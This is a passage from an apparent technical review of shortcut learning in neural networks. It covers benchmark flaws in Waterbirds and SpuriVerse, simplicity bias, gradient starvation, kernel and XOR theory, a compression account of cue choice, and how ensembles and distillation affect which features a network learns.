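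The paper's main subject is consistency training, which trains a model to give similar answers to related inputs, or across repeated attempts, without human labels. Five of its seven methods have the model label further examples itself and then train on those labels. On average, each of the five changed reliance on ambiance by less than 4 points. The other two methods train the model to treat a prompt with a misleading cue like the same prompt without it. Matching the model's internal activity on the two prompts raised reliance by 9.5 points on average, and matching its answers lowered it by 13.2 points. Over 20 runs, neither method showed a statistically significant tendency to raise or lower reliance.

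A model's answers can agree with each other whichever cue it uses, so it is unsurprising that agreement alone did little. The largest models, with 70 billion weights, may be an exception. Self-labelling reduced their reliance on the shortcut in nine of ten runs, by 25.5 points on average, but those runs cover only two versions of one model, with one run per method.

### Problems with the designs

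In Waterbirds, a low score on images of waterbirds on land can reflect class imbalance as well as reliance on the background. Landbirds make up 77% of the training images, and landbirds on land make up 73%. A network can therefore lower its loss by predicting "landbird" when it is uncertain or when an image resembles the largest group. For a waterbird on land, the background and the class sizes both favour that wrong prediction.

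Lim and colleagues' theory suggests why a large group matters. They study a simple linear network whose training data form clusters. If the centres of the clusters are at right angles to one another, the network learns the feature tied to cluster $k$ at a rate proportional to

$$\lambda_k = \bar{\sigma}^2 + \pi_k \lVert \mu_k \rVert^2,$$

where $\pi_k$ is the cluster's share of the data, $\mu_k$ is its centre and $\bar{\sigma}^2$ is the average variance within clusters. If all centres were equally far from zero and the variance were negligible, the network would learn the feature for landbirds on land about 3.3 times as fast as the one for waterbirds on water. The groups in Waterbirds share birds and backgrounds, so their centres are not really at right angles and the figure is only an illustration. UrbanCars avoids the problem by having two classes of equal size.

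Some of the labels in Waterbirds are also wrong. According to *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026), the original script assigned labels by searching for strings within species names, and it labelled the Western Meadowlark and the Western Wood-Pewee as waterbirds because "Western" contains "tern". Correcting the labels reduces the share of waterbirds from about 23% of the images to 21.1%, so roughly one in twelve images labelled as waterbirds shows a landbird. A network that correctly classifies a Western Meadowlark as a landbird is therefore marked wrong.

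Worst-group accuracy also depends on which images are chosen from each group, not only on how many. *Mind the Tail* (2026) compared ways of selecting a smaller training set from Waterbirds. With the number of images from each group held constant, selecting easy images gave a worst-group accuracy of 64.0%, and selecting difficult ones gave 52.2%.

The length of training matters still more. In Sagawa and colleagues' experiments, ordinary training had a worst-group accuracy of 6.7% after one pass through the Waterbirds data and 60.0% after 300 passes, while average accuracy rose only from 93.8% to 97.3%. A new method will therefore look much better if it is compared with a briefly trained network. Sagawa and colleagues also chose their training settings using a validation set in which each kind of bird appeared equally often on both backgrounds. They point out that a real project would probably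 have only a skewed validation set.

Planted cues may be easier to learn than natural ones. One red digit looks much like another, whereas a natural cue can be faint and vary from image to image. Garg and colleagues' comparison includes a collection of skin images in which coloured patches that nobody planted appear mostly next to benign lesions. With ordinary training, the AUC was 0.957 on all the images and 0.922 on those without patches. This drop is mild compared with the 0% accuracy on coloured digits, although the two results use different measures and the cues differ in how strongly they are linked to the class.

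A planted cue is not necessarily easy to learn. *Peel, Don't Whack* added a faint watermark to Waterbirds as a second shortcut, but the watermark had only a weak effect on its own. After adjusting it, the researchers estimated that it was still less salient than the background, and that both were far less salient than the bird. Their version improves on the original test by showing every test bird in every group, so differences between the birds cannot explain differences in results between groups.

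### Starting from real errors

Benchmarks with a planted shortcut were designed for networks that train on them. Large vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, have already trained on huge web collections, so a new skewed training set would reveal little about the shortcuts they use. They can be tested directly on Waterbirds, but *SpurLens* (2025) notes that they may fail because the pasted images look artificial, though all the models it tested showed a significant gap linked to the background.

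Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, therefore worked backwards from mistakes on existing multiple-choice tests. They gave the questions to GPT-4o, a model from OpenAI, and narrowed down its errors:

| Selection step | Questions left |
|---|---|
| All questions from four existing tests | 55,911 |
| GPT-4o answered wrongly | 11,225 |
| GPT-4o judged that a spurious cue could explain the error | 1,717 |
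| Human reviewers agreed | 194 |
| Generated pictures confirmed the effect of the cue | 124 |

In one example from Yang and colleagues, a person holds an umbrella in sunshine, which may lead a model to answer that it is raining. To check such a cue, they used an image generator to make ten pictures with it and ten without it, all with the same correct answer. They kept the question if at least one of three models was at least 30 percentage points more accurate on the pictures without the cue. Their benchmark, SpuriVerse, has 1,364 questions, one for each of the 124 original pictures and one for each of the ten pictures with the cue generated per original. These generated pictures can also serve as training data.

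The last step is not very strict, because with ten pictures of each kind, a gap of 30 points is a difference of three pictures. A model that gets 60% right with or without the cue would show such a gap by chance about 13% of the time, and at least one of three independent models would do so about a third of the time. The actual pass rate was 64% of the 194 questions, which suggests that most of the cues in SpuriVerse have a real effect and that some do not.

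On the original pictures, the best of 15 models reached 37.9%, below the 40.7% expected from guessing. These pictures are in the benchmark because GPT-4o got them wrong, so GPT-4o's score of 15.3% is largely a result of the selection. Other models may share its weaknesses, which would lower their scores too. The best score on the generated pictures was 51.5%, while the models got between 64% and 85% on randomly chosen questions from the same sources. Those questions may be easier for other reasons, so the generated pictures without the cue would be a fairer comparison.

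SpuriVerse covers 124 cues, drawn from errors that a model actually made, whereas Waterbirds has one. About a third of the cues involve things that often appear together, such as ski poles and skiing. But Yang and colleagues could not measure how strongly any cue was linked to an answer in the models' training data, and in some cases there may have been no link. For example, one of their categories is visual resemblance, which includes a model mistaking a mannequin for a real person. A model could make that mistake simply because the two look alike.

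## Why training favours the easier cue

When two cues predict the label equally well, networks usually learn to use the simpler one. This simplicity bias can persist even when the simpler cue predicts less well. Researchers first discussed the bias as a strength, because a network that learns a simple rule is less likely to overfit, but it becomes a problem when the simple rule is a shortcut.

### Scrambling one feature at a time

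*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) measures the simplicity of a feature by the number of cuts needed to separate the classes when the feature's values are laid out along a line. The simplest kind of feature needs one cut, at zero, because one class lies to the left and the other to the right. A more complex kind, in which the classes alternate in five bands, needs four cuts, though both kinds determine the label completely.

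Each example in one of their main datasets had 50 features, one simple and 49 with five bands. To find out which features a trained network used, they scrambled features by replacing the values in each test example with those from another example picked at random. The scrambled values still look normal, but they carry no information about the label. If accuracy falls to 50%, the network depends on the scrambled feature. If accuracy and the network's scores stay the same, the network does not use it.

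When Shah and colleagues scrambled the simple feature, the networks did no better than guessing, but scrambling all the complex features at once had no effect. The result was the same with one simple feature and 249 complex ones. The networks could have learned the complex features, because they reached 100% accuracy with them, using the same number of examples, when the researchers removed the simple feature from the data.

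They repeated the test with images that joined a handwritten digit to a photograph. One class always had a 0 and a car, and the other a 1 and a truck. Four standard image networks relied entirely on the digit, although one of them could tell the cars from the trucks with 95.4% accuracy when trained on the photographs alone. In Du's imbalanced label coupling, by contrast, the digit did not distinguish between two of the classes, so the network learned something from the photographs. Changing the training procedure can also alter the outcome. Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, trained networks in successive rounds designed to make them learn different features, and the later networks extracted substantially more information from the photographs.

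Simplicity bias can also lower accuracy on new data that resemble the training set. In another experiment, the simple feature was right only 95% of the time, while every complex feature was always right. The networks relied on the simple feature alone and reached about 95% accuracy on new examples. Their training accuracy was between 98% and 99.9%, so they had presumably memorised many of the exceptions. Shah and colleagues searched for the best learning rate, batch size, momentum and weight decay, so poor settings are unlikely to explain the lower accuracy on new examples.

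They also proved a theorem about a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. The data contain one simple feature, one three-band feature and many features of pure noise. In the three-band feature, one class occupies the middle band and the other class the two outer ones. The theorem assumes small random starting weights, large training batches and training of the hidden layer only. After a few steps, the network classifies new examples almost perfectly. Its weights on the simple feature are large, but its weights on the three-band feature have hardly changed, because early in training the two outer bands push each of those weights in opposite directions and nearly cancel out.

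### Predictivity and availability

Counting cuts does not explain why a network would favour a large background over a small bird. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) therefore distinguishes two properties of a cue. Predictivity is how reliably the cue indicates the label in the training data, and availability is how easily a network can extract it from the input.

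They varied the two independently in artificial data. Each example starts with two hidden numbers, $z_s$ for the shortcut feature and $z_c$ for the core feature. Each number tends to be positive in one class and negative in the other, and the distance between the class averages sets its predictivity. The network does not see these numbers directly. It receives a list of 100 values,

$$x = \alpha_s z_s w_s + \alpha_c z_c w_c,$$

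where $w_s$ and $w_c$ are random directions and the factors $\alpha_s$ and $\alpha_c$ set availability. Raising $\alpha_s$ makes the shortcut feature larger in the input without changing how well it predicts the label. In other experiments, they varied availability by passing a feature through random nonlinear layers, which made it harder to recover.

Some use of the shortcut feature can be justified if it adds information. Hermann and colleagues therefore calculated how much the best possible classifier would rely on it and subtracted that amount from the network's reliance. They call the difference shortcut bias, which lies between −1 and 1.

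When the core and shortcut features were each right 90% of the time, networks favoured the more available one. With a large enough difference in availability, they favoured the shortcut feature even when it was less reliable. In one such case, the shortcut feature was right 85% of the time and the core feature 90%, but the shortcut feature was 64 times as large in the input. The best classifier for these data gives the core feature about two and a half times as much weight as the shortcut feature. The bias towards the more available feature increased with the number of layers in the network.

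The same thing happened with images of a circle and a square, whose colours represented the two features. An 18-layer residual network favoured the feature represented by the larger shape's colour, even when that feature was less predictive. On Waterbirds, Hermann and colleagues kept the bird's predictivity at 99% and made the background more predictive. Accuracy on pictures where the bird and background didn't match fell much further than it would have for the best classifier. Making the background smaller or removing its colour improved accuracy on those pictures, which suggests that availability was part of the problem. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* uses a version of the coloured digits in which such a cue is prominent, with colour accounting for about 25% of all the variation in the images.

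A single hidden layer is enough to produce this bias if it is nonlinear. In experiments, networks with one ReLU layer were biased, whereas linear ones were relatively unbiased. Hermann and colleagues proved a corresponding result for two features, assuming that the network is extremely wide and that examples vary little within each class. They also replaced the exact formula for ReLU units with an approximation. Under these assumptions, a linear network has no bias towards either feature, whatever their availability. In a ReLU network, the direction of the bias depends on the sign of

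$$(a_1^2\mu_1^2 - a_2^2\mu_2^2)(a_1 - a_2),$$

where $a_1$ and $a_2$ are the availabilities of the two features, and $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ increase with their predictivity. A positive sign means a bias towards the more available feature. If the features are equally predictive, the sign is positive whenever their availabilities differ. For features that are right 90% and 85% of the time, the values of $\mu$ are 1.28 and 1.04, so the less reliable feature has to be only about 1.24 times as large as the other. The formula gives only the direction of the bias, which may be very weak near that threshold.

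### Gradient starvation

Once an easy cue has lowered the loss, little gradient remains for learning the others. With two classes, the usual loss for one example is $\ln(1 + e^{-m})$. The margin $m$ is positive if the network is right and grows with its confidence. The gradient is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{m}}.$$

This factor is 0.5 at the start, when $m = 0$. If an easy cue raises the margin to 5, the factor falls to 0.0067. It scales the gradient for every cue in the example, so a harder cue that the network has barely begun to use now receives a gradient about 75 times weaker.

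*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect gradient starvation and described how frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) demonstrated it by training a network with 500 hidden units to classify points on a plane. When no straight line could separate the two classes, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. After the points were shifted slightly so that a straight line could separate the classes by a narrow gap, the network used only the horizontal coordinate. Longer training, common forms of regularization and a different architecture did not restore the curved boundary.

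The paper's theorem applies to a very wide two-class network trained with the usual loss and a penalty on large weights. It assumes that two features differ in strength and that the training examples link them slightly, so that learning one affects the other. Then making the stronger feature even stronger reduces the trained network's response to the weaker one. Hermann and colleagues point out that "strength" here combines predictivity and availability, so the theorem does not separate their effects.

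*Gradient Starvation* illustrates the problem with a chess book in which a red arrow marks the best move in every position. A network can get every answer right by following the arrows. The book still contains the information needed to learn chess, but once the network follows the arrows, almost no loss remains to drive further learning. The paper adds that this starvation can be useful when the dominant feature also works on new data, because it keeps the network from overfitting to weaker features.

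Counterexamples limit gradient starvation. If the easy cue gives a counterexample a margin of −5, the factor that scales its gradient is 0.993, close to its maximum of 1. A cat on a lawn therefore continues to affect the weights long after the indoor cats have almost stopped, unless the network memorises that example.

There is some evidence of gradient starvation outside artificial data. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) studied image tasks in which texture matters and found that networks often learned from a few coarse patterns instead of many fine ones, even though the fine ones predicted the label better. It attributes this to gradient starvation.

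### The neural tangent kernel

In an extremely wide network, training barely changes the internal features, so the network behaves like a kernel model. Its measure of similarity between inputs is the neural tangent kernel. Mathematicians can split this kernel into separate patterns, called eigenfunctions, each with a number called an eigenvalue. If training minimizes squared error, the part of the label that matches a pattern and remains unlearned after time $t$ shrinks in proportion to

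$$e^{-\eta\lambda t},$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ the eigenvalue. A network learns a pattern ten times as fast if its eigenvalue is ten times as large.

Lim and colleagues showed that in a linear network, patterns tied to large clusters have large eigenvalues, so the network learns a shortcut feature early if most of the data share it.

Their second result concerns what remains at the end of training. It assumes that a linear network has reached the lowest possible squared error and that the labels nearly separate the clusters. If the cluster centres are also at right angles, the weight on the feature tied to cluster $k$ is, apart from its sign,

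$$w_k = \frac{\pi_k \lVert \mu_k \rVert}{\bar{\sigma}^2 + \pi_k \lVert \mu_k \rVert^2}.$$

Suppose one cluster has a share $\pi_k$ of 47.5% of the data and another has 2.5%, and both have centres $\mu_k$ at distance 1 from zero. If the average variance within clusters, $\bar{\sigma}^2$, is 0.1, their weights are 0.83 and 0.20. If it is 0.001, the weights are almost equal, at 1.00 and 0.96. So if examples within each group vary a lot, as real photographs do, the features of a rare group have little influence even after training has finished.

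One disputed explanation for shortcut learning is that the usual loss continues to reward larger margins after every training example is correct. Lim and colleagues added a penalty on large outputs to counteract this. They proved that as the penalty grows, a linear network approaches the squared-error solution, which still favours the larger groups. Rewarding larger margins is therefore not the only cause of shortcut learning.

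They also tested an 18-layer residual network on Waterbirds and CelebA, measuring how closely different labels matched the patterns with the largest eigenvalues. The shortcut labels matched better than the correct ones. But they had chosen those shortcut labels by inspecting the network's test predictions, not by fixing a cue in advance. Another test did use a cue fixed in advance, a coloured patch in one corner of images of digits. The match with the shortcut label improved as the patch grew from 1 by 1 to 7 by 7 pixels.

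### The XOR problem

These kernel results do not cover nonlinear networks whose internal features change during training. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) studied such a network in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*. Each input is a list of $d$ numbers, each 1 or −1. The label depends on whether the first two numbers differ, which is the XOR rule. Neither number predicts the label on its own, so the network has to learn them together. The third number is the shortcut feature, which matches the label in most examples, and the rest are noise.

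The theorem applies to a two-layer ReLU network trained by stochastic gradient descent, with new examples at every step. It assumes small starting weights, a small learning rate, many hidden units and large batches. The most restrictive assumption is that the share of counterexamples shrinks towards zero as $d$ grows. If training runs for about as long as the network would need to learn XOR without the shortcut, then as $d$ grows, accuracy approaches 100% on examples that fit the shortcut and 0% on counterexamples.

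In the proof, the weights on the shortcut feature soon begin to grow exponentially during training. The weights for XOR can also grow exponentially, but they start behind by a factor of about $\sqrt{d}$. The network soon classifies most examples confidently using the shortcut, which shrinks the gradient for XOR. This is the same mechanism as gradient starvation, but in a network that can change its features.

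If counterexamples make up a constant share of the data, the theorem no longer applies. In simulations with $d = 100$, networks eventually learned XOR when this share was large enough. LaBonte and Muthukumar also analysed a simplified version with a single hidden unit. While the XOR weight is still small, it grows at the rate

$$R(\lambda) = 2\lambda(1-\lambda)\ln\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda},$$

where $\lambda$ now stands for the share of counterexamples. The rate is 0.40 when counterexamples make up 10% of the data, 0.09 at 1% and 0.014 at 0.1%. Going from 10% to 0.1% therefore slows the growth by a factor of 29, and the rate approaches zero as the counterexamples disappear.

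Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, had found a similar pattern in experiments with other logical rules. Simpler or more reliable shortcuts delayed the learning of the core rule, and even a shortcut almost as complex as the core rule caused some delay. With unlimited new examples, networks still learned the core rule perfectly when the shortcut matched it in 99% of them. With a limited dataset, slower learning was associated with worse final results. When the networks could learn the rules in stages, they made progress on the shortcut and the core rule at the same time, rather than learning the shortcut first.

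### The cost of a cue in bits

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, ask how the choice of cue depends on the amount of data. They treat learning as a search for the shortest description of the training labels. Imagine sending the labels to someone who already has the images. The message first describes a rule for predicting the labels and then supplies whatever information the rule leaves out. Apart from a part that is the same for every rule, the expected length is

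$$\text{total cost} = L + N \times D.$$

$L$ is the number of bits needed to describe the rule, $N$ is the number of labels, and $D$ is the average number of excess bits per label compared with the best possible prediction.

Suppose that a shortcut costs 100 bits plus 0.5 per label, and the intended concept costs 1,000 bits plus 0.05 per label:

| Labels | Cost of the shortcut | Cost of the concept |
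|---|---|---|
| 500 | 350 | 1,025 |
| 2,000 | 1,100 | 1,100 |
| 10,000 | 5,100 | 1,500 |

The shortcut is cheaper below 2,000 labels and the concept is cheaper above. In general, the switch comes at

$$N^* = \frac{L_{\text{concept}} - L_{\text{shortcut}}}{D_{\text{shortcut}} - D_{\text{concept}}},$$

which here is 900/0.45 = 2,000.

If the shortcut is perfect in the training data, it needs no extra bits per label, and the concept cannot need fewer. The shortcut therefore takes 100 bits however many labels there are, while the concept always takes at least 1,000. More data of the same kind never causes a switch to the concept, as in the original cat and dog table.

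Even a few counterexamples change this. Suppose that the concept determines every label and the shortcut is wrong for a share $\lambda$ of them. A rule based on the shortcut does best if it gives its answer a probability of $1 - \lambda$, which costs $-\lambda\log_2\lambda - (1-\lambda)\log_2(1-\lambda)$ bits per label. With the same costs of 100 and 1,000 bits for the two rules, the switch comes at these points:

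| Share of counterexamples | Excess bits per label | Labels at the switch | Counterexamples among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.286 | 3,140 | 157 |
| 1% | 0.081 | 11,100 | 111 |
| 0.1% | 0.011 | 78,900 | 79 |
| 0 | 0 | never | none |

The number of labels needed rises 25-fold from the first row to the third, while the number of counterexamples halves. In this example, looking for about a hundred counterexamples would therefore work far better than enlarging the whole dataset.

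Marty and colleagues also describe an upper limit, beyond which more data makes a classifier less robust. This can happen when a rule more complex than the concept fits the training data better but fails elsewhere. Suppose the first example had a third rule that takes 5,000 bits to describe and leaves no excess bits when encoding the labels. Beyond 80,000 labels, this rule would give a shorter total description than the concept, so the concept would give the shortest only between 2,000 and 80,000 labels.

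In one experiment, networks learned to judge whether a handwritten digit was 5 or higher. 15% of the labels were flipped, so the digit's shape predicted the label only 85% of the time. Half the images came from each of two environments in which red and green had opposite meanings, so colour alone predicted nothing. Each environment also had its own set of 50 watermarks, one of which appeared on each image. A network that memorised all 100 watermarks could identify the environment, interpret the colour and predict even the flipped labels. The networks relied most on the digit's shape at intermediate dataset sizes. With more data, they switched to the watermarks, which would not help in a new environment.

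Across many variants of these tasks, the correlation between the predicted and observed switching points was 0.976. Nobody can compute the shortest description of a rule, so Marty and colleagues estimated it by training networks on each cue separately and adding up the excess loss until the network had learned the cue. A "simple" rule is therefore one that a network learns from few examples. The theory can predict which of two cues a network will use from how quickly it learns each one alone, but it does not explain why one is quicker to learn. The real networks also switched gradually, whereas the theory predicts that they drop one cue entirely for another.

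Marty and colleagues suggest that earlier training on varied data makes the concept easier to learn, because the network has already learned part of it. A pretrained network could then switch from the shortcut to the concept with fewer labelled examples.

### Early cue precision

The order of the training data may also matter. In *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) define cue precision as the probability that a shortcut feature matches the label. They varied it at the start of training, then continued training on data in which the shortcut was highly reliable.

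In one experiment, each handwritten digit had a texture that could indicate its class. The researchers tested the networks on conflict images, in which digit and texture belonged to different classes. After one pass through the shortcut-rich data, a small convolutional network classified the digit correctly in 63.3% of these images if the early precision had been 25%, 12.5% if it had been 75%, and 3.2% if it had been 100%. A small attention-based network was much more accurate, with 95.4% correct after an early precision of 25% and 48.0% after 100%.

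The benefit was much less durable on CIFAR-10 photographs with an added texture. This table gives the accuracy on conflict images, averaged over two convolutional networks:

| Early cue precision | Before shortcut-rich training | After 1 pass | After 48 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30.5% | 4.7% | 0% |
| 50% | 15.4% | 0.6% | 0% |
| 75% | 8.8% | 0.2% | 0% |
| 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

With ten classes, a precision of 10% means that the texture carries no information about the label. Starting training at this precision gave almost no protection once the texture became reliable. The networks still recognised objects poorly at that stage, so using the texture could still reduce the loss considerably. Gradient starvation could have protected them if they had already learned the core feature well, because little gradient would then have remained for learning the shortcut.

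Park and colleagues also tested whether degrading the images would help. They trained simple classifiers on fixed features from seven image representations. Average accuracy on conflict images was 56.9% when the texture was uninformative, 11.4% when it was perfectly predictive, and 5.6% when the images were also degraded. Degrading an image does not make the texture a less reliable cue, and it may hide more of the object than of the texture.

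### Agreements and disputes

Counterexamples are decisive in the starvation, XOR and compression accounts, but the accounts differ on what else would help. In the XOR analysis, a network with enough counterexamples may just need longer training, whereas in the compression account the outcome depends on the number of labels. The XOR simulations cannot separate these two factors because they use new examples at every step, so longer training also supplies more labels. With a fixed dataset, longer training may only help the network memorise the counterexamples it has.

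Hermann and colleagues found linear networks relatively unbiased, while Lim and colleagues derived a shortcut bias in linear networks. The results are compatible because Hermann and colleagues varied the size of a feature in the input, whereas Lim and colleagues varied the number of examples in each group. They also made different assumptions about variation within groups. The theorem of Hermann and colleagues assumes that this variation is small, which Lim and colleagues consider risky because group size then has almost no effect on the final weights in their own analysis.

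Some researchers give gradient descent a smaller role in explaining the bias towards simple functions. According to the overview in *Sometimes less is more* (2026), they argue that far more settings of a network's weights produce simple functions than complex ones, so training is more likely to find a simple one. This would explain why the bias appears in so many networks. The bias is not inevitable, however, as the overview also mentions networks with specially designed activation functions that favour complex solutions.

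The optimizer, the method that adjusts the weights, also affects which cue a network learns. *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) trained small networks on digits with a coloured patch that matched the class, then swapped the patch colours for testing. Accuracy was 66.6% with stochastic gradient descent and 86% with Adam, a widely used alternative. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compared stochastic gradient descent with Muon, a newer optimizer that learns features at a more even pace. In its digit task with a spurious pixel, stochastic gradient descent did better when the pixel was faint, because its preference for the dominant feature then favoured the digit, while Muon did better when the pixel was bright. An explanation based only on how common simple functions are would not predict these differences.

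Much of the evidence comes from toy data. The theorems cover idealised data and simplified networks that are linear, have a single hidden layer or are so wide that their internal features barely change. The tests of the compression account used small networks on altered digits. The experiments on early cue precision added textures artificially, even to real photographs. Support from more realistic images comes mainly from the background changes in Waterbirds and the study of coarse and fine textures. Shah and colleagues found that networks completely ignored other features, but this may also be peculiar to artificial tasks. On Waterbirds, an ordinarily trained network still classified 60% of the worst group correctly, which it could not have done from the background alone.

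## Why a network may learn only some of a class's features

A network may learn only some of a class's features even when the training set covers the class well and contains no shortcut. A car has wheels, windows and headlights, and any one of them is usually enough to recognise it. A network that detects only wheels can label most photographs of cars correctly, but it fails when the wheels are hidden.

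In *Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2020) developed a theory of how a network comes to learn only some of a class's features. They call data "multi-view" when each class has several features that are each enough to identify it. They wanted to explain why averaging the outputs of several networks (an ensemble) improves accuracy even when the networks differ only in their random starting weights.

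### One feature per class

Their thought experiment has two classes with two features each. Suppose wheels and headlights identify cars, while ears and eyes identify cats. In each class, 80% of the images show both features, 10% show only the first and 10% show only the second. Every image also contains one feature of the other class at a tenth of the normal strength. For instance, a headlight may look a little like a cat's eye.

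Early in training, the network learns one feature for each class, such as wheels for cars. It can then recognise every car with visible wheels, which is 80% + 10% = 90% of the cars. These images soon contribute almost nothing to the gradient, as in gradient starvation. The other 10% still have a high loss, but they are too few for the network to learn headlights from, so it memorises their accidental details instead. Training accuracy therefore reaches 100%, but test accuracy is only about 90%.

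That figure counts every new car without visible wheels as an error, which is slightly too pessimistic with two classes. If the faint trace is the cat feature that the network has learned, the network classifies the car as a cat. If it is the other cat feature, the network has to guess, and correct guesses would add 2.5 percentage points to accuracy. The formal theory assumes many classes, so a guess is almost always wrong.

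Wheels are a core feature, and the training set contains cars without visible wheels, so the errors come from neither a shortcut nor partial coverage. An ordinary in-distribution test also reveals the errors, because it includes the same share of incomplete images.

### Averaging several networks

Which feature a network learns depends on its starting weights. Some of its units may happen to respond slightly more to wheels than to headlights, and training amplifies this difference until the network can recognize most of the cars in the training data by their wheels alone. With other starting weights, it learns headlights instead. Allen-Zhu and Li proved that the network can learn either feature even if one is consistently somewhat stronger in the images.

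Suppose one network has learned wheels, another has learned headlights, and both are given a car with only its headlights visible. The first network gives "car" a score of 0, the second gives it a score of 1, and both give "cat" a score of up to 0.1 because of the faint trace. The average is 0.5 for "car" and at most 0.1 for "cat", so the ensemble classifies the image correctly. A simple vote between the two networks could have ended in a tie.

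If each network picks either feature with equal probability, the chance that all $L$ networks miss the one visible feature is $2^{-L}$. Since 20% of the images show only one feature, the ensemble's error is

$$0.2 \times 2^{-L},$$

which is 10% for one network, 5% for two and 0.6% for five.

### Distillation

Running ten networks takes ten times as much computation as running one. Knowledge distillation avoids this by training a single network, the student, to reproduce the outputs of the ensemble, the teacher, on the same training images. These outputs are "soft", meaning they give a score to every class, such as 90% car and 10% cat.

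Soft outputs can transfer features that ordinary labels do not. Suppose the student recognises cats only by their ears, and the training image shows a car whose headlights look a little like a cat's eyes. The student already labels the image correctly, so the label "car" has almost no effect on its weights. But the ensemble detects both features of each class, and gives "car" a score of 2 and "cat" a score of 0.1. The student gives "cat" a score of 0, and it can match the ensemble's score only by learning to detect a cat's eyes.

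In self-distillation, the teacher is a single network of the same design with different starting weights. The student keeps the features it has learned itself and adds those of its teacher, which gives it about three quarters of all the features. Allen-Zhu and Li proved these bounds, where $\mu$ is the share of images that show only one feature clearly:

| Training method | Error on new images |
|---|---|
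| One network | between 0.49μ and 0.51μ |
| Ensemble | at most 0.001μ |
| Student of the ensemble | at most 0.001μ |
| Self-distillation | at most 0.26μ |

The proofs concern a two-layer convolutional network and a very large number of classes, each with two features. The features must be at right angles to one another or overlap only slightly, and incomplete images must be rare. In the paper's main example, a dataset with $k$ classes has about $k^{0.2}$ incomplete images per class, or about four if there are 1,000 classes. With thousands of such images, a network might well learn the second feature.

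### Evidence from real networks

Allen-Zhu and Li tested the theory's predictions on CIFAR-100, the collection of small photographs in 100 classes. These are the accuracies of two residual networks:

| Training method | 34 layers | 28 layers, wider |
|---|---|---|
| One network | 71.7% | 76.4% |
| Average of ten networks | 76.9% | 81.1% |
| Ten networks trained jointly as one | 68.9% | 73.2% |
| Student of the ensemble | 73.7% | 79.0% |
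| Self-distillation | 73.1% | 78.1% |

Ten networks trained jointly did worse than a single one, so the ensemble's advantage does not come from its size. The accuracies of the single networks varied by only about 0.4 points, so averaging did more than compensate for a few badly trained networks. For kernel models, which cannot learn new features, joint training was instead better than averaging, and distillation transferred little or none of the ensemble's advantage.

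In another experiment, networks learned from only one eighth of an existing network's internal features. In one case, this restriction reduced a single network's accuracy from 76.1% to 69.2%, but the ensemble's only from 79.6% to 78.2%. Many images must therefore contain several sets of features that are each nearly enough to classify the image. On artificial data without this structure, averaging the networks' outputs did not seem to improve accuracy.

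Distillation raised accuracy less than the theorem predicts. The 34-layer student gained only two of the ensemble's five points. When Allen-Zhu and Li averaged ten such students, accuracy rose by another two points, so the students had probably still learned different features.

*Revisiting Self-Distillation* (2022) raises a further objection. If a student adds new features to those it learns from its teacher, using that student as the next teacher should add still more. The paper reports three rounds of this on CIFAR-10. The first round usually helped. In the second, accuracy fell in all six settings without data augmentation (random changes to the training images) and rose in three of the six with it. The theory predicts a smaller gain in each round, which would be hard to detect in this experiment, but it does not predict a fall in accuracy.

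The paper's alternative explanation is that self-distillation leads to flatter minima, solutions whose loss changes little when the weights change slightly. Its results on a dataset of house numbers do not fit this explanation well, because the first student was more accurate than its teacher (95.9% against 95.2%) but had a slightly sharper minimum.

Ensembles also help language models when training text is scarce. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) trained models on 200 million tokens (words or pieces of words). An ensemble of three models, each with 300 million weights, had a lower loss than they estimated for a single model of unlimited size. Distilling an ensemble of eight models into one kept 83% of the improvement. They cite the multi-view theory as an explanation, though a lower loss alone does not show that the models learned different features.

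### When one feature is easier

The theory depends on the features being about equally easy to learn. Shah and colleagues tested this condition with two datasets. In the first, all features were equally complex and fully predictive. Networks with different starting weights relied on different features, and averaging ten of them raised accuracy from roughly 75% to about 95%. The second dataset also had a simpler feature that was random in half the examples. Every network relied on that feature and made the same mistakes, so accuracy stayed at 75% however many networks they averaged. An ensemble is therefore unlikely to correct a shortcut that is easier to learn than the core feature.

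Distillation may even increase reliance on a shortcut. In *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?*, Cheng, Agarwal and Amiri (2025) distilled networks they had trained with methods meant to reduce reliance on shortcuts. On Waterbirds, CelebA and two text datasets, the students were generally less robust than their teachers, especially when the students were much smaller. Using a larger teacher did not reliably help. *Investigating the Robustness of Subtask Distillation under Spurious Correlation* (2026) found that the distillation method also affects robustness, in tests on images with artificial shortcuts.

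### Confident answers from a few pixels

A network may need only a small part of an image to classify it confidently. In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) looked for the smallest set of pixels that keeps a network confident in its answer. Their procedure repeatedly hides the pixel whose loss reduces the network's confidence least. On CIFAR-10, less than 5% of an image's 1,024 pixels, or fewer than about 51, were enough on average for 99% confidence.

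They call the problem overinterpretation: the network finds strong evidence for a class in parts of an image that mean nothing to people. Four people who saw only the selected 5% of pixels identified 19.2% of the images, compared with about 94% for full images in earlier work. An 18-layer residual network gave these results:

| Training images | Test images | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Full | 95.2% |
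| Full | Selected 5% of pixels | 94.8% |
| Selected 5% of pixels | Selected 5% of pixels | 95.0% |
| Random 5% of pixels | Random 5% of pixels | 51.3% |

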